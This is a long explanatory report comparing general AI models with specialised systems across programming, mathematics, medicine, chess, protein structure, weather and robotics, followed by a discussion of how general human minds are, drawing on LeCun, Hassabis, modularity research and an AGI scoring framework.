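GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text about equally well, yet their general scores differ by up to 22 points. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length, so later training can greatly raise a model's general score without better pretraining. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's figures, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then rapid improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

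GPT-4.5 is evidence to the contrary. It was not a reasoning model, but it predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. This comparison is only suggestive, because it is a single case and the models' later training may also have differed. But it fits the early history of language models, when, according to Epoch AI, predicting ordinary web text was enough to overtake specialised systems on many language tasks.

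A mixture of the two explanations fits best. Pretraining gives a model broad abilities that nobody trained one by one, and these are the best evidence for a deeper general ability. Later training adds skills in the areas that developers pay for, and some of the improvement carries over to related areas.

A model built this way is general whichever explanation accounts for more of its breadth, but the balance between them affects the cost of adding the next task. If spillover is strong, a model will often be good at work its developer never considered. If spillover is weak, as Epoch AI puts it, somebody has to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and breadth will keep growing only while revenue and investment do.

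Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for, to see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

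## Specialised systems and general models compared on the same tasks

Giving a general model and a specialised system the same task is one way to test Kelly's engineering rule that an all-purpose machine does each job less well than a purpose-built one. But the rule is about machines built with similar resources, and the systems compared in practice rarely are. General models usually have far more funding and are often several months newer than the specialised systems. If a general model wins, a customer may be better off using it, but a specialised system built with the same resources might have done better still.

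### Competitive programming

OpenAI made an unusually close comparison between two of its own models. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school pupils, with six problems worth up to 100 points each. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 that it had trained further on programming problems. Engineers also designed a search procedure for the contest. The model generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The procedure ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

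According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156, so the hand-designed selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model, without that procedure. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that o3 had used the most computation to write. They scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

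The general model o3 learned to do some of what engineers had designed for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs.

Specialising did help the older model, o1. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1,673. Extra training raised it to 1,807, and the full search procedure raised it to 2,214. An early version of o3 reached 2,724. However, o3 had far more reinforcement learning than o1, so the comparison doesn't show how well a specialised o3 would have done.

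Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from specialising more directly in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They fine-tuned two of NVIDIA's general models on solutions to contest problems written by a stronger model, and also gave the smaller one some reinforcement learning. With one attempt at each problem of the 2025 olympiad, the small model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of full marks, and the large one's from 45.5% to 50.7%. The small model therefore scored higher after this training than the large one had before it, though the large one uses about eighteen times as many weights for each token. But GLM-5.2, a general model without this extra training, scored 66.0%.

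NVIDIA's team then prepared a version of the large model for the 2026 olympiad and ran it during the contest, with the same time limit as the pupils and no internet access. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human scored 498.27. The run used up to 760 GPUs. The team's standard search procedure averaged 521.72 points in five later runs, so tailoring the system to this contest may have added little.

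*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that by October a general model, GPT-5.6, had done better, scoring all 600 points. It used a harness that makes it solve the problems and review and verify its work over several sessions. The same system got full marks in the 2026 physics olympiad and 97.2 out of 100 in chemistry. The programming scores may not be strictly comparable, because NVIDIA's system ran before the problems were public.

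A general model can also use a contest-style search without contest training. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems by adding such a search to gpt-oss-120b, a general model with published weights (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

### Olympiad mathematics

In mathematics, the best-known specialised systems led general models for about a year. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and learns from the proofs that pass.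 AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, but neither of the two in combinatorics.

Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages. A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model Gemini, called Deep Think, worked directly in ordinary language and solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the olympiad's president confirming the gold-medal score. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI got the same score, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that former medallists, not the olympiad's graders, marked its proofs.

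Both results came from models trained in mathematics. DeepMind, for example, trained Deep Think further on proofs and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips for olympiad problems. But developers no longer needed a separate system for geometry or an expert to translate each question.

A version of NVIDIA's Nemotron trained for olympiad mathematics officially took part in the 2026 olympiad. It scored 30, one point above the gold-medal threshold, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five general models on the same problems, giving full marks for a complete proof and none for a proof missing an essential step. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, both in Anthropic's agent software and in AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks. Another general model, GLM 5.2, scored 20.7 points in its developer's software and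 32.0 in AutoFyn, with no change to the model.

Other AI models audited the AutoFyn proofs, and three former medallists reviewed the audits. AI grading can be generous. For example, the Nemotron team's automatic graders gave the team's system about 32 points, two more than the official graders did. A two-point error wouldn't change the ranking here, because Fable 5 was twelve points ahead.

### Unsolved problems

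Olympiad problems have known solutions, so a test on open conjectures is closer to research. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested general models on 492 unproved statements about integer sequences. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. They had only a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much of their $50 budget was left.

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the conjectures, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. AlphaProof Nexus, a much more elaborate system that DeepMind built for proving theorems, had settled 9% at a similar cost per solution. Adamczewski also gave the general models either a library of 476,000 papers or a more complex harness that let them delegate work, but neither helped.

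The scores are weaker evidence against specialised systems than they first appear. AlphaProof Nexus also relied on a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was two or three months older than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so part of the gap may come from better general models. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, so success on them is weak evidence of how well these systems would do on famous problems.

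Work on famous mathematical problems in 2026 provides separate evidence. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A line of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a better grid and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs per point would grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of *n*. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

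The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not built specifically for mathematics or given software to search through proof strategies. Its knowledge of many branches probably helped, since a system limited to geometry would have had no number theory to draw on.

In August, an internal version of Astra produced new results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens for all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. Astra is a general-purpose model rather than a mathematics system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents it as a leading model for operating computers, browsing, software engineering and professional work.

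A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it while working with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. General models therefore produced the major results whose origins are clearest, though in this case a person chose the direction.

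### Medicine and finance

The first comparisons in medicine used exam questions. In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model with extra medical training, correctly answered 86.5% of a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Later that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4, a general model, by changing only how they asked the questions. For each one, they showed GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers, had it reason step by step, and took the most common answer from several attempts with the choices in different orders. In finance, GPT-4 also outperformed Bloomberg's specialised model, BloombergGPT.

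Test results from 2025 and 2026 are less uniform. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), models fine-tuned for medicine did no better than general models at questions about treating HIV, except for Google's MedGemma, which often came second. *LiveClin* (2026) tested models on whole clinical cases and found that OpenAI's general models o3 and GPT-5 did best among the models, though experienced doctors did better. But in *GastroGPT*, experts marked answers out of 10 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 5.6 and 7.8, while a model customised for gastroenterology averaged 8.3. The cases were simulated, and the model's own developers ran the test.

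The sharpest disagreement concerns OpenEvidence, a system for doctors that answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature. A study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models scored higher on all three sets of questions. On exam questions, Gemini answered 97.4% correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

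Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have seen the answers to these public questions in training. The researchers therefore added 100 questions from real doctors, and twelve doctors rated the responses without knowing their source. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that two outside experts found this part the most convincing. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to help build a competing one and had hidden this conflict of interest. The lead researcher replied that they had disclosed their interests properly.

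Soon afterwards, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. In this study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, again without knowing which system wrote each answer. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first for usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

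The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, who may ask it the kinds of question it answers well. The company also sent out the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed the evaluation. However, Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence and planned the analysis in advance. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points on questions from a public benchmark, and its lead was also smaller among doctors who didn't use it. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which may have hurt GPT-5.5, whose answers were usually shorter.

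Both studies may be right about the questions they covered. Adam Rodman, an outside expert Spichak interviewed, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A third comparison fits his approach. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, ChatGPT-5 Thinking got better ratings on treatment decisions than OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device.

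Specialised and general systems also differ less in medicine than their names suggest. In Feng and colleagues' study, the systems compared with OpenEvidence could search the web but had little instruction on how to answer doctors. A hospital that gave a general model good medical sources and a carefully written prompt would have turned it into a specialised product, and might get much of OpenEvidence's advantage.

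### Chess

Specialised software is still clearly better than general models at chess. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much. The strongest human players are rated a little above 2,800. Stockfish, a chess program, is rated above 3,500 on lists of computer players.

In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model tested, o3, had a chess rating of about 758. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), where it was about level over twenty games with Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,200. But it only had to choose each move from a list supplied by Stockfish, which prevented illegal moves. A player rated 2,200 should get about one point in 1,800 games against one rated 3,500.

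These ratings depend heavily on how researchers set up the games. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) quotes an estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model than o3, played at about 1,750. Models released later in 2026 may play better than any of these, but they would have to be much better to match Stockfish.

The transformer design alone doesn't explain the poor results. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a Llama language model trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2,630, higher than most grandmasters'. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that combining a language model with a search through possible moves has also produced grandmaster-level play. The Llama chess model is a specialised system with a general design, much as AlphaZero's chess player is a specialised product of a general method.

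AlphaZero's network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to decide which lines of play to examine more deeply. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The process starts from random play and repeats, with each improved network making the next search better.

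In DeepMind's 2018 match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of the time 155 times and lost six, with the rest drawn. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, because its network was better at choosing which positions to examine. AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess, whereas people had refined Stockfish's knowledge by hand for years.

AlphaZero is evidence against Lighthill's view that good performance requires people to build in detailed knowledge of each problem. Its method also worked in mathematics, where AlphaProof treated each step of a proof like a move in a board game and used Lean to check whether the proof had succeeded.

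### Protein structure and weather

Dedicated models still lead in protein structure and weather forecasting, although people rarely test a language model alone on these tasks. A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold starts from the order of the units and looks up related proteins in other species. If two units far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded shape. The network uses many such clues to work out the position of each atom.

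In a 2020 contest to predict newly measured protein structures that the organisers kept secret, AlphaFold's predictions had a median accuracy score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other entry. A general language model may have learned how AlphaFold works from all the papers about it, but it lacks weights trained on the measured positions of atoms in well over 100,000 structures.

The next major version, AlphaFold 3, was broader. It predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and it beat many tools built for just one of these combinations. A specialised system can therefore lose to a broader one even when both are narrow compared with a language model. The tasks in this case involve the same physics and much of the same data.

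DeepMind's weather model GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the next six hours. It then uses that prediction to make the next one. A ten-day forecast takes forty steps and less than a minute on one TPU. In tests in 2023, GraphCast was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the quantities measured. The conventional forecast solves physics equations on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own learned model alongside its conventional one since February 2025.

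Microsoft's Aurora, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, is a single model pretrained on many kinds of atmospheric data and then fine-tuned to forecast air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclone tracks and detailed weather. It outperformed existing forecasting systems at all four. Like AlphaFold 3, it can do a wide range of tasks, but only within its field.

### Robotics

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Developers used to train a separate policy for each task from many human demonstrations. Generalist policies learn from demonstrations of many tasks, often on different robots, and many start from a model already trained on images and text.

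The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). It ran the trials in random order, and the people running them didn't know which policy controlled the robot. Policies first trained on many tasks were more successful and coped better with changed conditions than policies trained on a single task. They also learned complex new tasks from a fraction of the demonstrations that single-task policies needed.

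A likely reason is that training on one task can also teach skills useful in others. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 contest of 50 simulated household tasks. The entry learned to pick up objects it had dropped, although demonstrations of the single tasks didn't explicitly include this. If a robot dropped a cup while training for one task, what it learned could help it pick up a dropped plate in another.

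*RoboCasa365* (2026) trained four policies on 300 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each, to test how much the starting model matters. The three that started from generalist robot models all beat the fourth, Diffusion Policy, a method that developers often use for single tasks. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 did best. Because all four policies learned the same 300 tasks, the experiment compares starting points and designs but doesn't show how a policy trained on only one task would have done.

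Fine-tuning a model for a single task still often gives the best result. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested models on real robots, and π0.5, a generalist model, did best overall when it was fine-tuned separately for each task. A version trained on all the tasks together, with only about 50 demonstrations of each, did worse overall but beat the task-specific version on some tasks. None of the models was reliable. Their success rates averaged 20% on tasks that need two arms and 8% on tasks with soft objects.

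The generalist approach to training policies is therefore ahead in robotics, but these policies are general only across physical tasks. They also take weeks to train on a cluster of chips, while developers can train a single-task policy in hours, according to *Mini Diffuser* (2025). A factory whose robot makes the same movement all day has little reason to wait for a generalist policy.

### General models that use specialised tools

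A general model can beat most people at chess if its harness lets it run the chess engine Stockfish. Supporters of specialisation could say that Stockfish plays the game and the language model only passes on the moves. Supporters of general models could reply that one system can now play chess, predict the shape of a protein and explain both to a beginner.

One way to judge such cases is by which part of the system does the work that used to be hard. In chess that part is clearly Stockfish, and if a model runs AlphaFold to predict a structure, it is AlphaFold. The model interprets the request, chooses the program and interprets the output. Hanson expected people to keep this kind of work while computers took the narrow tasks. In these cases the work is still divided that way, but software does both parts.

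Mathematics is different because the general model does much of the hard part. In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini agents write proof outlines with gaps and can call AlphaProof to fill individual gaps. Adamczewski found that newer general models solved more conjectures without AlphaProof. They still used Lean, which checks proofs but doesn't find them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several lesser-known Erdős problems and a specialised system, Aristotle, translated the proofs into Lean. By August, OpenAI had its general model do the translation too.

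Proof-checking software remains valuable even if a general model finds the whole proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and nobody could read that much in a reasonable time. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs within about a day.

A model that can write programs can also make its own tools. For example, o3 wrote a slow program to check a fast one. The slow program was specialised software for a single problem, and o3 didn't need it again. This works for tools that take a few minutes to write, but a model can't replace AlphaFold this way, because AlphaFold depends on a large collection of measurements and a long training run.

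Tool use therefore counts against the claim that AI software as a whole will stay specialised, since a user can take many unrelated tasks to one system. It also counts against the idea that one network will be best at everything. The generality of a model with tools depends on whether a suitable tool exists and whether the model recognises when to use it.

### The results side by side

The table gives the main comparisons. In several of them, the systems took different tests or had different resources, so the last column shows how they compared as people used them, not at equal spending.

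| Task | Specialised system | General model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming olympiad, 2024 problems | o1-ioi: 213 of 600 | o3: 395.64 | General |
| Programming olympiad, 2026 problems | Contest-tuned Nemotron: 535.4 of 600 | GPT-5.6 with a harness: 600 | General |
| Mathematical olympiads, 2024 and 2025 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI model: 35 of 42 each (2025) | General |
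| Mathematical olympiad, 2026 | Olympiad-trained Nemotron: 30 of 42 | Claude Fable 5: all six problems | General |
| 492 open conjectures, 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus: 9% | Three models: 22–30% | General |
| Medical exam questions, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4 with special prompting: 90.2% | General |
| Medical exam questions, 2026 | OpenEvidence: 89.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 97.4% | General |
| Doctors' questions to OpenEvidence, 2026 (accuracy, wins minus losses) | OpenEvidence: +24.7 points | Three models: −21.1 to −1.5 points | Specialised |
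| Chess | Stockfish: above 3,500 Elo | o3: about 758; Gemini 3.1 Pro: about 2,200 with a list of moves | Specialised |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold | Little direct testing | Specialised |
| Weather forecasting | GraphCast, Aurora and similar models | Little direct testing | Specialised |
| Robot manipulation, 2025 | Policies trained on one task | Policies trained on many tasks first | General (among robot tasks) |

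### What decides the winner

Kelly's rule fails as a forecast about the systems people can actually use. It holds best where the data are least like text. General models do well at law, programming and mathematics partly because people have written so much about these subjects, in much the same form as the answers the models have to give. Data on the atmosphere at a million points form a very large table of numbers. GraphCast's design takes into account how neighbouring points affect one another, whereas a language model would have to write the numbers out one after another.

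Checkable answers help general models and specialised systems equally. Developers can use them to train general models by reinforcement learning, and a model can discard its failed attempts, which helps explain the rapid progress in programming and mathematics. The result of a chess game is as easy to check as a proof in Lean, and AlphaZero learned from such results alone. In medicine, answers often cannot be checked quickly, so the outcome of a comparison depends on who asks the questions and who judges the answers, and two careful studies can reach opposite conclusions.

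Speed matters most when a task needs a huge number of small, similar steps. The chess engine Stockfish can examine tens of millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a few dozen words about one. A proof or a diagnosis involves fewer steps, but each may draw on a different piece of knowledge, so a model with broad knowledge has the advantage.

A small specialised model can be the better choice even if a general model scores higher, because it is cheaper to run. In the NVIDIA results, fine-tuning raised the small model's score by about 160 points out of 600, but the large model's by only about 30, because the large model could already do much of what the training covered. A firm that can afford the best general model will probably gain less from specialising than a firm that needs a model cheap enough for millions of requests.

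The general models also won some of these comparisons because they came later. OpenAI published o3's better results about six months after o1-ioi competed, and Deep Think beat AlphaProof's score within a year. AlphaFold, however, has stayed ahead of language models since 2020. Developers want general models to program better anyway, so improvements to these models help in programming contests, but they do little to help predict the positions of atoms.

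A developer could probably make a language model much better at chess by training it on more games, as the Llama experiment suggests. But Stockfish is free, and a model needs far less training to learn to run it than to match it.

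## How general human minds are, and how AI models' abilities differ

The chess program Stockfish reliably beats every human player and every language model. Yann LeCun takes chess as evidence that people are specialists too, and if he is right, they are a poor measure of generality.

### LeCun's case against human generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks their ancestors needed to survive, such as moving around and handling objects. An educated adult can do many things, but can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The researchers' counterexample to the idea that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics, is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen plays about as well as a human can, but they conclude that he is good at chess only by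 human standards, because a program that is not particularly hard to write plays much better.

Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that people are weak at chess because they have too little speed and memory to search much of the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer match an adult at draughts than to make it match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that sight and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over very few. Walking feels easier than long division because the brain is well adapted to walking and not at all to long division.

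The paradox is a good reason not to rank tasks by how hard they feel, but it is a less reliable guide to what machines will do well. Children learn to talk without lessons, which suggests that evolution prepared people for speech, yet language models write fluently. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports LeCun's explanation that language is easy and the physical world is not. The supply of data probably matters as much. People have written an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable record of what their hands do and feel.

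### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for success across all computable environments. Hassabis considers a system general if its design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks the human brain and large AI models both come close to this. The Decoder notes that he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. People play chess imperfectly, but he was more impressed that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747.

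Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or attention. They argue that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, which they doubt, people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems in practice. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

The chess program Stockfish illustrates how much the limits matter. Anyone with enough paper could follow its instructions by hand, but in 2018 it examined 60 million positions each second. At a minute per position, a person would need about 114 years without sleep to do one second of its work.

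Following instructions is also different from learning, and no computer can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time and data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument for this in the 1960s. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The second program's sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. If the brain is roughly a computer, as Hassabis says, this applies to brains too.

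However, nobody needs to predict a sequence designed to defeat them, and the reply by Goldfeder and colleagues has a similar weakness. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, the number of possible rules has more than 300,000 digits. Any finite system can represent only a tiny fraction of them, but nearly all the others have no pattern to learn. Chess is a better argument because it is a definite task with simple rules. People have practised it for centuries and still play it badly compared with computers.

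LeCun and Hassabis agree on more than their tone suggests. Both accept that a finite system has to favour some tasks and that people can learn a remarkable range of them. They disagree about whether that range should be called "general" and whether it is a sensible goal for AI. Neither has settled the empirical question of how much useful work is beyond human ability.

Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about language models, though less than one might expect. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with every cognitive ability people have. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough. LeCun thought language models would never reach AGI, because they cannot predict the consequences of actions in the physical world.

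### Specialised parts of the mind

Psychologists also disagree about whether the mind is one general reasoner or a set of specialised parts. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language depend on modules, fast automatic systems that each handle one kind of information and ignore most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, so the visual system evidently does not use the measurement.

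Fodor thought no module could do general reasoning, because anything people know may be relevant when they decide what to believe. A farmer wondering whether a well is safe might consider chemistry, last week's rain and the honesty of the man who dug it. Fodor regarded general reasoning as the part of the mind that science understood least.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, thought reasoning was specialised as well. They compared the mind to a Swiss army knife, with different tools for different problems that early humans regularly faced. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. People are asked which cards they have to turn over to find out whether the rule is broken. Most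 don't give the correct answer, which is E and 7.

People do much better when the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults and the cards describe a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides found that people did similarly well with rules about invented tribal customs, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. She proposed that people have a special ability to detect cheats. Dan Sperber and others later improved performance on rules that had nothing to do with cheating by changing which cards seemed relevant, so the case for a cheat-detecting module is weaker than it first looked. Anyone who has had the logic explained can also apply it to the letters and numbers, so the experiments are better evidence of which reasoning comes easily than of what people can learn.

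Infants seem to have some specialised abilities before they have learned much. Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that babies start with a few systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, other agents, number and the geometry of places. Researchers study these systems by measuring how long babies look at something, because babies look longer at what is new or unexpected. Six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12, so they have a rough sense of number.

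Linda Hermer and Spelke tested how toddlers find their way in a rectangular room with one blue wall. Each toddler watched someone hide a toy in a corner and was then turned around until disoriented. Toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often, although the blue wall distinguishes these two corners, which have the same shape. Adults easily use the wall to tell them apart. Spelke suggested that language lets people combine separate systems in a thought such as "left of the blue wall". Other researchers found that toddlers do use the coloured wall in a larger room, so the systems may be less isolated than she supposed.

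Even if much of the human mind is modular, people can still have broad abilities, because a mind's breadth depends on what its specialised parts can do together. The same is true of a mixture-of-experts model.

### Correlated scores and culture

Human test scores suggest that people have a general ability, though they may not settle the matter. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in classics also tended to do well in French, mathematics and even telling musical notes apart. Many later studies have confirmed the pattern. In a varied set of tests, a single factor typically accounts for 40–50% of the differences between people, close to the share Epoch AI found for AI models.

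As with AI models, a correlation between test scores doesn't show what causes it. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, showed in 1916 that such a correlation could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests then share about 250, half of what each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5.

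The correlation also describes differences between people, whereas LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what people have in common. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate, but human minds would be just as broad.

Cultural skills such as reading are better evidence that human minds are general. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a system for reading, yet most children can learn to read. Brain scans show that reading relies heavily on a particular patch of visual cortex, which must have had other uses before writing existed. People can therefore use an old, specialised part of the brain for a new purpose, though they usually need years of teaching.

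The ability to be taught may be the most unusual human specialism. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to two-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about three quarters right and the apes about a third. Because people learn from each other, each generation can start from what the last one knew. Hassabis's examples of science and airliners depend on this accumulation, since no single person could have invented a 747.

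A comparison between software and "human thinking" can therefore refer to three things: the few jobs one person does well, the many others that person could have learned given enough years, or all the jobs humanity does at once because different people have learned different things. Today's general models already know about more subjects than any individual. Whether they can also learn as many new subjects as a person can is a separate question, and this ability to learn is where culture makes people look most general.

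### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds an individual well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. They divided that range into ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. They based the division on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of correlated test scores. They left out physical skills because they wanted to measure only mental abilities.

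| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

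Storage here means keeping new information from recent experience, such as the plot of a film, the steps of a procedure or a user's correction. Retrieval means recalling existing knowledge fluently and avoiding invented facts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives separate scores for these two parts of retrieval. Both models got 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts, so GPT-5 had made no measurable progress on either part.

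The maximum for each ability is the level of a well-educated adult, and a model gets no credit for exceeding it. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that proves famous conjectures would score no higher there. This suits a definition of human breadth, but the total can't show how far ahead of people a model is in its best subjects.

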